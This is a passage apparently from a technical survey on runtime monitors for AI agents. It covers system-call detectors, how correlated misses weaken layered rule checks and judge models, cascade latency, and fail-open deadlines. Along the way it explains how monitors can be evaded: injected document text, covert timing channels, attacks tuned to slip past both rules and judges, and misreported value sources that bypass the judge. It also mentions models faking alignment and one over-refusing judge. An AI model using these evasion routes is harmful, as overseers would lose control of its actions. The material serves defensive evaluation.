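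### What system calls leave out

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, examined how much a record of system calls helps to identify harmful agent sessions. They collected 4,047 sessions, some with attacks of 12 kinds, and trained or prompted ten detectors to tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. They tested each detector with the system calls alone, with the conversation and tool descriptions alone, and with both. Unlike the systems above, the detectors judged sessions after they had ended and blocked nothing.

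The scores below are averages over the ten detectors. A score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Kind of attack | Conversation | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking data through a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| False entries in an audit log | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
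| Planted text in documents the agent retrieves | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Steering the agent's later choices | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A leak through a log never appears in the conversation, so only the system calls give it away. Planted text has the opposite profile, because an agent that reads a misleading document makes the same system calls as one that reads an honest document. With both kinds of evidence, the detectors averaged at least 0.83 on all 12 kinds of attack. (The second row rests on only 11 harmful sessions.)

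According to King and colleagues, three kinds of attack leave no trace in either record: a tool that returns false content, a message encoded in the timing of calls, and information hidden in blank spaces. In the first and most ordinary kind, a tool might report a wrong figure that the agent then puts in the status report, and every system call would be legitimate.

Whether a system call is suspicious also depends on what is normal for the particular agent. Falco, a widely used open-source tool, detects suspicious system calls on servers. Its standard rules scored only 0.57, presumably because a coding agent routinely does things that would be odd on a server. One detector, trained only on Claude Code sessions, scored 0.66 on sessions from a different agent. It relied on the number of file paths under `/tmp`, where Claude Code keeps its cache and the other agent often wrote nothing.

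### A search that looks like a theft

Suppose the developer asks where the project sets its timeout, and the agent runs `grep -r timeout .`, which searches every file in the folder. The search opens `.env`, reads it, finds no match and prints nothing from it. A theft of the passwords begins with the same two system calls. The difference lies in what the program then does with the contents in its own memory, where it needs no system call.

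Tether assumes the worst case for commands like this, which led to 17 of its false positives. *Tether* describes the problem as a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls.

AgentBouncer's model has instructions to refuse access to credential files unless the task requires it. That would work well here, since `grep` would report one unreadable file and search the others. But if the project's own software needs `.env`, the same refusal would break the tests the agent has to run.

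Argus lets the search read the file and marks the process as having touched sensitive data. The mark passes to the agent along with the search's output and stays for the rest of the session. If the agent later installs a package from a registry that the operator has approved, Argus no longer accepts the connection automatically and has its model judge whether the agent might be sending the password. This only moves the decision from the read to the send, where the system calls still don't show whether the agent is sending the password.

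Knowing what the user asked for helps the model that decides, so AgentBouncer and Argus both give it the user's task. This carries the usual risk that an attacker has influenced the text. In Joos and Pradel's test, 14.1% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could add a justification to the task description, compared with 7.1% when the attacker couldn't.

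## Whether layered checks miss the same actions

Every check described so far lets some harmful actions through, so an operator may want to run several. If a rule check passes the command that deletes the team's branches, a judge model may still stop it. How much the judge adds depends on whether it tends to miss the same actions as the rules, and the operator can't work that out from the two miss rates alone.

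### Misses multiply and false positives add up

Suppose the rule check misses 13.4% of harmful actions and the judge misses 10.5%. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, both miss 13.4% × 10.5%, or 1.4%. In general, independent layers with miss rates *m*₁ to *m*ₖ have a joint miss rate of

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ.

False positives accumulate instead, because any layer can block an action. If the layers have false-positive rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ and err independently here too, the share of acceptable actions that at least one of them blocks is

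1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₖ).

Five layers that each block 2% of acceptable actions together block 9.6%, or about 19 of the 196 acceptable actions in the tidying job. (A system can also block only when two layers agree, as the two stages of Claude Code's auto mode do, which lowers false positives and raises misses.)

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection gained by layering safety techniques depends heavily on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one out of ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

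Real layers fall somewhere in between. For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint miss rate as

*m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

where φ is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same actions. Even a φ well above zero leaves the second layer with some value, as long as it stops anything that the first lets through. Overlap is also welcome among false positives, since two layers that block the same 2% of acceptable actions cost the user only 2%.

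### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority output is used. The method assumes that programs written independently fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat that an interceptor should meet. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

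Each program then ran on the same million test cases. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and eight failed on some of the cases. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The matter seems to have been largely settled by 2001, when Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity*. They called the assumption of independence untenable but accepted that separate versions improve reliability somewhat.

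The programs didn't need to share any code to fail together. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of harmful actions are easy, and each of two judges misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard, and each judge misses 60% of those. Each judge then misses 10.5% overall. Even if the judges err independently on the easy actions and independently on the hard ones, their joint miss rate is

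0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.8%,

which is more than three times the 1.1% that multiplying 10.5% by itself would give. The excess is the variance in difficulty, so the more difficulty varies, the worse the problem gets, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains.

Different AI systems make errors on the same hard cases. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of models choosing actions in agent loops, in which the errors of 14 competent systems were concentrated in the same 141 situations.

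*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this model to versions built by different methods and showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. If one judge in the example is replaced with a rule check that misses 10.5% of the easy actions and 10.5% of the hard ones, the joint miss rate falls back to 1.1%, because the rules miss the judge's hard actions no more often than its easy ones. If the rules did best on the actions that the judge misses most often, the joint rate would be lower still.

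Reliability engineers often summarise shared failures with a beta factor, the probability that the cause of one channel's failure also makes the others fail. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful actions and fail independently, both will miss the same action one time in 10,000. With a beta factor of 10%, common causes alone make both layers miss one in 1,000. Halving each layer's miss rate then only about halves the joint rate, which would fall to a quarter if the layers were independent.

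### One rule check and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap by testing a rule check and four AI judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions. A check should block 560 of these, warn about 180 and allow 379. The rule check comes from a system that Yang also built, and looks for 174 patterns in the text of an action. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Every check received the action without the conversation that led to it, and could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which sends the action to a human.

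Here are two of the pairs, with "review" counted as a catch:

| | Two judges | Rules and one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates separately | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Joint miss rate found | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Equivalent independent layers | 1.3 | 2.1 |

When one of these two judges missed an action, the other missed it too about half the time. The rules were slightly less accurate than the second judge, but adding them to the first judge left only a quarter as many misses as adding the second judge did.

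The last row is Yang's own measure, the number of independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate found. It is

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges *g* is simply 0.105, so the measure is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and the result is about 2.1. It comes out slightly above two because the pair missed seven actions together where independence predicts eight.

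The measure is lowest when the less accurate layer also misses every action that the more accurate layer misses. This minimum is 1 if the two miss rates are equal, and it rises as they move apart, so a pair with very unequal miss rates can score well above 1 without any independence.

The other pairs look similar. With "review" counted as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules with any one judge to between 1.9 and 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to less than 1.7 layers. Changing vendor hardly helped. Pairing a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with any one of the others gave the equivalent of about 1.3 layers.

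Yang also measured what each check adds to a stack that already has three judges. Across the four possible sets of three judges, and again with "review" counted as a miss, the rule check stopped 86 harmful actions that the three judges had let through, while the fourth judge stopped 22. A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule check's miss rate by a fifth, but the judges were already catching all the actions it newly caught.

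Studies of model panels that label text also find shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judge models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict less than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt for checking product data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them worth 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing family helped somewhat. These figures count votes, which are a different quantity from Yang's layers. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study in which three agents sorting cases had a joint error rate 3.5 times what independence predicts.

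### Where the rule check stops helping

Yang's test favoured the rule check on two of its three collections of actions. One had been used to tune the rules, and for the other, Yang's team had added a rule whenever a test case exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of these two collections.

The third collection covered subjects the rules weren't written for, such as cloud credentials and databases, and the rules missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions (52.9%). Even if its misses are independent of its partner's, such a layer lets through about half of what the partner misses. Independence is also hard to judge in this collection, because the miss rates are so unequal that the rule pairs' scores of 1.75 to 2.05 are only slightly above their floors of 1.54 to 1.73.

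Results were weaker again on another team's benchmark. Of 558 risky shell scripts, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. When the rules were paired with a judge, the overlap in the scripts they missed was only about halfway from complete overlap to the level expected if their misses were independent. Most of this overlap was associated with the difficulty of the scripts.

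Yang does not claim that rules and judges are independent, because no pair passed the statistical test Yang had set for establishing independence. With "review" counted as a catch, the rules and any one judge missed at most ten actions in common, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

The actions were also fixed in advance, and no attacker adapted to the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then concentrate on getting it past the judge. The 1.3% is therefore an estimate for actions like those in the collections, and an attacker who looks for actions that both the rules and the judge miss could succeed much more often.

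Finally, the results depend on what counts as stopping an action. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, much more often than the other checks did. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those answers count as catches, which makes it easily the most accurate judge, but an ordinary 9.8% if they count as misses. The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better. For example, its errors appeared less correlated with those of the other judges. Which count is right depends on whether a person actually reviews the action and decides correctly, and Yang had no data on that.

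### Attacking an assembled stack

Yang compared separate verdicts on the same text. In a deployed stack, one layer can change what the next one receives, and an attacker can target the stack as a whole. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested such a stack, though on a chat model rather than an agent. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and ran an automated search for wordings that would get it to answer 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, did nearly all the blocking, so they also tested the other six without it to see how weaker layers combine.

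With no safeguards the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. These are the figures for the six:

| Estimate or measurement | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Strongest of the six safeguards alone | 64.7% |
| Product of the six separate rates | about 14% |
| Requests that got past all six in separate tests | 47.3% |
| Assembled stack, attacked as a whole | 57.3% |

The product is far too optimistic because the safeguards mostly fail on the same requests. Much of that comes from difficulty: how readily the unprotected model answers a request accounts for 71% of the correlation between safeguards. (In Yang's data the share of the judges' overlap due to difficulty came out anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured it.)

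The third row already accounts for this overlap, yet the assembled stack still did ten points worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance in the search may explain part of it. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard present had a correlation of only 0.62. By the formula for two layers, both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests, although each succeeds on 74%. Counting only the requests on which six separate runs all succeed will therefore understate how often a single run succeeds against the whole stack, even if the layers don't interact. Whatever the cause, testing the layers separately overestimated the stack's protection.

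The evidence that the safeguards interact is clearer for harmless requests, where no search was involved. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards alter the model's input instead of passing or blocking it, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a second set of harmless requests, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly, the stack refused 398 of 400.

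The strongest safeguard, the classifying model, let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another, though the second kind was tried about a thirtieth as often. An estimate of how well a stack of safeguards works therefore applies only to the attacks used in the test. The experiment covered single requests to two small, old models, so its percentages don't carry over to agents. But software that edits an agent's input or returns an error message to it can produce the same sort of interactions.

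### The same guardrails around different models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested layered guardrails on agents in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents with different roles, all using the same model, ran the plant while an attacker sent them misleading messages. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, which could happen, for example, if an operator disabled a protection system. The ten available guardrails included a second person's approval for serious actions and a lock that stops anyone from bypassing certain alarms.

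| Agents' model | Attacks that succeeded, no guardrails | Attacks that succeeded, all ten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.1% | 20.2% | −6.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.4% | 38.5% | +2.1 points |

Each percentage comes from nearly 290 sessions, so the increase for Haiku could easily be chance, and the decrease for GPT-5.4 mini is only just larger than chance would readily explain. The models differed more when Lee and colleagues added a safety adviser, one of the five agents, to a plant in normal operation with every guardrail on. Successful attacks fell from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 33.3% to 43.1% with Haiku. The adviser used the same model as the agents it advised, and in the logs Haiku's adviser approved many false claims of authority that GPT-5.4 mini's adviser vetoed. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may well have the same weakness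 it is meant to catch.

Lee and colleagues also suggest why the guardrails did so little for Haiku. The guardrails act on structured requests, and Haiku seems to have put more of its harmful instructions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails did not detect as actions. If so, adding more guardrails of the same kind wouldn't close the gap in coverage.

Another part of the study is more encouraging about using different models. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models, and each model failed in 9% to 12% of them. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. This is very close to the result expected if the models had failed independently at those rates, with about 55 sessions defeating at least one model and almost certainly none defeating all four.

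This seems to conflict with Yang's finding that judges from different vendors miss the same actions. One possible explanation is that chance events decide how a long session with five agents ends. Two runs with the same model might then also fail in different sessions, and the low overlap would reflect chance more than differences between the models. Lee and colleagues ran each model with only one random seed, so they can't separate chance from model differences. Their upper bound on the benefit is a panel in which every model must approve an action. Such a panel would also accumulate every member's false positives.

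### Shared weaknesses among safety techniques

Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to AI alignment, the attempt to give models safe goals and behaviour in the first place. AI companies increasingly say that their approach is defence in depth because no single technique is reliable enough. Dung and Mai argue that the risk then depends on which conditions would defeat several techniques at once, and they compare seven techniques with seven such conditions.

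Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI, or from a supervisor weaker than the model. According to the paper, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One is that judging an answer is no easier than producing it, which would make the feedback unreliable whoever gives it. Another is that the model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. A company that used all three techniques would have three layers that could fail for the same reason.

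Other combinations look better in theory. Debate and representation engineering, for example, have mostly different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is faking. Representation engineering involves looking for concepts such as honesty in a model's internal activity and adjusting them, which doesn't depend on anyone judging answers. Both could still fail if a model generalises badly from its training to new situations, a weakness shared by six of the seven techniques.

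Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument, not measurement. Their table shows whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how likely the condition is, and one likely condition matters more than several unlikely ones. They also leave out monitoring, which includes checks on an agent's actions. Such checks may be a useful addition because some don't depend on the model's goals. A credential without permission to delete shared branches is just as effective when the model has learned to fake good behaviour. A judge model trained in the same way as the agent offers less assurance that the check is independent of the agent's goals.

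### Choosing layers and measuring the stack

The evidence favours adding a different kind of layer over adding another judge. Yang's comparison covers only pattern rules and chat models, but the reasoning about hard cases suggests choosing layers that have difficulty with different actions, which often means giving them different evidence. A judge that reads the conversation and a monitor that reads system calls miss different actions, as King and colleagues found with leaks through log files. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) notes that published designs rarely give their monitors different sources of evidence, and that a single injection can subvert several monitors.

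A layer in a different place may also raise coverage, which a second check on the same tool call cannot do. If Yang's judge checks 90% of an agent's harmful actions, adding the rule check at the same point cuts the share of harmful actions that take effect from about 19% to 11%, and nearly all of what remains is the 10% that neither check covers.

Whichever layers the operator chooses, it has to test them together by running a set of harmful and acceptable actions through all of them, then again with one layer removed at a time to see what each contributes. The operator should also record which model actually answered. In Yang's study, the service answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with an older model than the one requested, and in 36 of those the substitution was visible only in the log of model names. Changing the model can greatly affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of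 the 560 harmful actions and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95, although the newer model also blocked far fewer acceptable ones.

Testing can support only modest claims. If a stack stops all of 300 harmful actions, the operator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of actions like those. Supporting Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion with the same confidence would take about 30 billion test actions. Butler and Finelli made this point at NASA about aircraft-grade software, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that at very low failure rates, no feasible experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently, and that the arguments for assuming independence are too weak to replace such an experiment.

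## How much delay checks add, and what is left unchecked to save time

A check that can stop an action has to finish before the action takes effect, so the agent usually waits for it. Operators can shorten the wait by checking fewer actions or checking them less thoroughly, but either can let harmful actions through.

### A model of the delay

Many systems run a fast check on each action and pass only the doubtful ones to a slower check, usually a judge model. This arrangement is a cascade, and the delay it adds to a run is

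*N* × *s* × (*f* + *e* × *t*),

where *N* is the number of actions, *s* is the share of them that the system checks, *f* is the time the fast check takes, *e* is the share of checked actions that go on to the slow check, and *t* is the time the slow check takes.

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, timed a judge model at 1.2 seconds per action and a fast check at under 5 milliseconds. For a task with 50 actions, those times give:

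| Arrangement | Added delay |
|---|---|
| The judge checks every action | 60 seconds |
| The judge checks 60% of actions, and the rest are exempt | 36 seconds |
| The fast check covers every action and passes on 31% | 19 seconds |
| The fast check covers every action and passes on 3.1% | 2.1 seconds |
| The fast check covers 60% of actions and passes on 3.1% of those | 1.3 seconds |

Exempting 40% of the actions saves 24 seconds if the judge would otherwise check everything, but less than one second if a good fast check is already in place. An operator with such a check therefore has little reason to exempt anything from it.

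*N* is fixed in the model, but a check can change how many actions the agent proposes. *StepGuard* compares judge models on AgentDojo with every tool call inspected. The paper's own judge, also called StepGuard, took 0.60 seconds per call and made 4.22 checks per task, for a total of 2.53 seconds. An earlier judge, ShieldAgent, took 0.90 seconds per call and made 5.86 checks per task, for a total more than twice as long. ShieldAgent probably made more checks because it blocks more acceptable calls, and the agent then tries something else.

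### Measured delays

The delay a model adds depends heavily on how much it writes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The check is a language model with 30 billion parameters, but it answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word) meaning "allow" or "block", and takes a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) describes AgentRedGuard, a much smaller classifier that returns a probability instead of writing text and takes about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

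Judges that give reasons for their decisions are slower. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a judge that answers "execute", "ask" or "refuse" and gives a reason. It takes 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent's own step takes 3.75 seconds. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests TRIAD, whose judge writes a longer analysis and can send the agent back to revise its plan. TRIAD increased the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds.

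| Check | What it examines | Set-up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast layers of Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and Iqbal | Actions | No language model | Under 10 ms per run of about two actions |
| Uber's guardrail, Pal and colleagues | Users' requests and final replies | 30 billion parameters, one accelerator, network time excluded | 19–25 ms median |
| AgentRedGuard, Dingeto and Leeney | Tool results, before the agent reads them | 142 million parameters, ordinary processor | About 39 ms median |
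| Rule check, Taneja and Weber | Agent commands | No model, same machine as the agent | 67.6 ms median |
| Llama Guard 3, timed by Chen and colleagues | Steps | 8 billion parameters, one A40 GPU | 0.15 s |
| StepGuard, *StepGuard* | Tool calls | 4 billion parameters, AgentDojo tasks | 0.60 s average |
| Judge in Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and Iqbal | Actions | 35 billion parameters, two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 1.2 s average |
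| Safety Sentry, Chen and colleagues | Steps | 4 billion parameters, one A40 GPU | 1.57 s |
| TRIAD, Sun and colleagues | Plans and tool calls | 9 billion parameters, one A100 GPU | 5.10 s average, including the agent's revisions |

The times in this table are a poor basis for ranking the checks. StepGuard and Safety Sentry are the same size, yet StepGuard writes about 196 tokens in 0.60 seconds and Safety Sentry about 78 in 1.57 seconds, so much of the difference probably comes from the hardware and serving software. Uber's model had a median delay of 95 milliseconds in one of Pal and colleagues' tests and about 20 in another. It also appears faster than Taneja and Weber's rules, although matching a rule takes far less computation than running a language model, and looking up an address in a list takes microseconds. Taneja and Weber's figure may include the time taken to call the check from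 the harness.

How much a delay matters also depends on the agent's speed. Safety Sentry's check took 42% as long as the agent's step, whereas StepGuard's checks took up only 7% of total task time.

### What the slower checks offer

The extra seconds TRIAD takes mostly help the agent finish legitimate work. Sun and colleagues tested it with four agent models on Agent Security Bench. On average, TRIAD cut attack success from about 74% to 10% and raised the share of attacked cases in which the agent completed the user's own task from 28% to 69%. They also put an earlier judge, TS-Guard, into the same framework with one of the agents. It stopped attacks slightly better, but the agent refused nearly everything and completed at most 1.3% of the tasks.

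At 5.1 seconds per step, the checks would add over four minutes to a 50-step task. The delay may be shorter in ordinary work, because an attack gives the judge more reason to require a revision. In the attacked runs, the judge required one in 16% of its verdicts, and one further attempt resolved 93% of those cases. The longest delay for a single step was 24 seconds.

The 1.57 seconds per check doesn't include the time the user takes to answer when Safety Sentry's verdict is "ask". In the main test, Safety Sentry asked about roughly 5% of the actions it should have let through, and on an email service absent from its training, it asked about 16.5%. At the lower rate, a 50-action task that needs no questions would still get two or three. If the user takes 30 seconds to answer each, the questions add about 75 seconds, roughly as much as the 50 checks. The operator can change a threshold to get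 fewer questions, but then more actions that deserved a question go ahead without one.

Some of the judge's delay is avoidable. Safety Sentry writes its verdict before the explanation for the user, so a harness could start an approved action without waiting for the explanation.

### Agent-Sentry's cascade

Sequeira and Iqbal designed Agent-Sentry to keep most actions away from the judge. It records where the value of each argument came from, such as the user's request, a trusted tool or text that an outsider could have written. An action then goes through up to three layers:

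1. A classifier estimates the probability that the action is malicious from 17 features, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources and the tools that ran before. The meaning of the text plays no part in its decision. Below a probability of 0.33 it allows the action, at 0.66 or above it blocks it, and in between it passes the action on.
2. An allowlist holds values from earlier legitimate runs, such as known recipients. If the values are familiar and come from trusted sources, it allows the action. Otherwise it passes the action on.
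3. A judge model compares the action with the user's request, using short excerpts of any untrusted text that supplied a value, and makes the final decision.

Suppose a user says "pay the bill from bills.txt" and the file contains a new account number. The classifier can't decide because the number comes from an untrusted file, and the number isn't on the allowlist. The judge can match the payment to the user's request. If an attacker has added "use this account instead" to the file, the judge should detect the instruction that came with the number. A forged invoice that contains no instruction may still get past the judge, as Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge.

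In the main test, the classifier decided 96.1% of actions, the allowlist 0.8% and the judge 3.1%. The cascade added 0.073 seconds to a run that took 4.3 seconds in total. A run had about two checked actions, so sending both to the judge would have added 2.4 seconds instead and made the run more than 50% longer.

The saving depended on the agent's task. Only 1% of a banking agent's actions reached the judge, compared with 15% for a shopping agent, whose legitimate purchases often use details from product listings that outsiders wrote.

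The effect on detection depends on how closely the tasks resemble those the system learned from:

| | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, main test | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Cascade, main test | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Cascade, original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | 90.9% | 64.4% |

(AgentDyn is a similar benchmark with more open-ended tasks.) On familiar tasks, the cascade is only slightly less accurate than the judge alone. Out of 10,000 runs, including 100 attacks, it would stop one or two more attacks and block about 160 more legitimate runs. On the original benchmark tasks, it blocks more than a third of the legitimate runs. Those tasks often leave every important detail to a file or message, as in "read payments.txt and pay the bill". The classifier was trained mostly on more explicit requests, so it mistakes this for an injection.

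The paper's abstract gives better results for these benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed. These come from a version that uses hand-written rules instead of the classifier and was tested on the same runs that supplied its rule combinations and allowlist. When Sequeira and Iqbal held some runs back for testing, this version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. In the main test, it also sent ten times as many actions to the judge, which would add about 0.74 seconds to a run by the formula above.

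A cascade is fast because most of the first layer's verdicts are final, and this limits how much the judge can contribute to defence in depth. If the fast layers wrongly approve a share *a* of harmful actions and pass on a share *u*, and the judge misses a share *m* of those, then the cascade misses

*a* + *u* × *m*.

Even a perfect judge can't bring the overall miss rate below *a*, because an attacker who can make the classifier confident that an action is safe bypasses the judge. The two miss rates therefore don't multiply as they would if every action needed both approvals. The classifier is partly open to manipulation because the agent reports where each value came from. Agent-Sentry also searches the untrusted text for the same value, but an agent under an attacker's influence might reword the value and misreport its source. The tests replayed recorded runs, so no attacker could adapt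 to the classifier's decisions.

### Exemptions, caches and smaller models

Agent-Sentry also saves time by checking only tools that change something, not those that retrieve information. A web fetch would therefore go unchecked, although it can leak data. Claude Code's auto mode similarly exempts file edits inside the project. Every exemption lowers coverage, so it makes sense to exempt only actions that can do little harm in any context, rather than all actions that are usually harmless.

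Uber's guardrail checks only the user's request and the agent's final reply, so the delay it adds stays the same however many tools the agent calls. Pal and colleagues chose this design to defend against malicious customers, and state that it does not inspect the agent's actions between the request and the reply. The guardrail may block a reply that reveals stolen data, but the agent may already have emailed the same data to someone.

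A system can also store verdicts and reuse them when the same action comes up again, so the repeated check adds almost no delay. But a stored verdict can go out of date just as an approval can, so a safe cache would have to tie it to the user's request and the policy as well as to the exact script. A stored verdict can also be too broad, which is how two attacks got past AgentBouncer.

About 93% of the text that Uber's model processes is instructions and policy, which are the same for every request. To save time, the server stores the model's intermediate results for that part and processes only the new text. The model still evaluates every request instead of reusing an old approval, so this doesn't reduce coverage.

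The choice of model involves a harder compromise. Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Pal and colleagues compared several models on one production agent:

| Model | Median delay | Attacks approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 11% | 49–67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, chosen | 95 ms | 15% | 99–100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 7% | 96–99% |

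The time limit ruled out the slowest of these three models. That model approved less than half as many attacks as the chosen one but blocked slightly more legitimate requests. The limit also ruled out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because sending each request to an outside server took too long.

Small models can do a narrow job well. In Dingeto and Leeney's tests with three agent models, AgentRedGuard cut attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points and raised no false alarms on harmless data from real agent runs. It looks for surface signs of an attack, such as a fake audit notice that tells the agent to copy in an outside address. Like other content filters, it can't catch an agent that is merely overeager.

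### Running the check beside the agent

If a check runs while the agent is working, the user waits only for the part of the check that outlasts the agent's step. A 1.57-second check run alongside a 3.75-second step would add no delay.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, lets developers check the user's request either while the agent runs (a parallel guardrail) or before it starts (a blocking guardrail). OpenAI's documentation warns that an agent with a parallel guardrail may already have used tools by the time the check fails. That risk is reasonable if the agent's first step only reads local files, but not if it could send an email.

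Checks on tool calls are harder to overlap with the agent's work, because the check can't start until the agent has proposed the call, and the agent often needs the result before it can continue. If the harness runs the call during the check, a refusal may come too late, as AgentSentinel's sometimes did. The harness can avoid this by letting the agent work ahead and holding back the effects of its actions until the check finishes, but this requires software that can hold them back.

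### When the answer is late

An operator can also limit the delay by setting a deadline. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building company agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside security service, which has one second to answer. When Microsoft announced the feature, the check failed open, meaning that the call went ahead if the service didn't answer in time. Microsoft's 2025 set-up guide for administrators described a setting for this case, which allowed the call by default but could be changed to block it.

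Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 are harmful. When the checker answers in time, it stops 90% of harmful calls and blocks 1% of acceptable ones. It answers late for 5% of calls.

| | Never late | 5% late, fail-open | 5% late, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls that run | 2.0 of 20 | 2.9 of 20 | 1.9 of 20 |
| Acceptable calls blocked | 10 of 980 | 9 of 980 | 58 of 980 |

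Failing open, which allows a call when the check answers late, reduces coverage to 95% and lets through nearly 50% more harmful calls. Failing closed, which refuses the call instead, blocks almost six times as many acceptable calls. A task with 50 calls would have a 92% chance of at least one late answer, so failing closed would cause a needless refusal in nearly every such task, though a second attempt might succeed.

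The example assumes that checks on harmful calls are late no more often than checks on other calls. That is optimistic, because a model takes longer to read a long input and an attacker may be able to pad the input. If the checks on 30% of the harmful calls were late, 7.4 of the 20 would run under a fail-open rule.

Average times are therefore a poor guide to whether a check will meet its deadline. StepGuard's average of 0.60 seconds leaves only 0.4 seconds of a one-second limit for the network and slower cases. At 30 or more requests per second, the slowest 1% of Uber's checks took over 100 milliseconds. If slow answers occur independently, a run with 50 such checks has about a 40% chance of at least one slow answer. Uber's service does not process the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit. This keeps the delay predictable, but the application still needs a rule for whether those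 requests go ahead.

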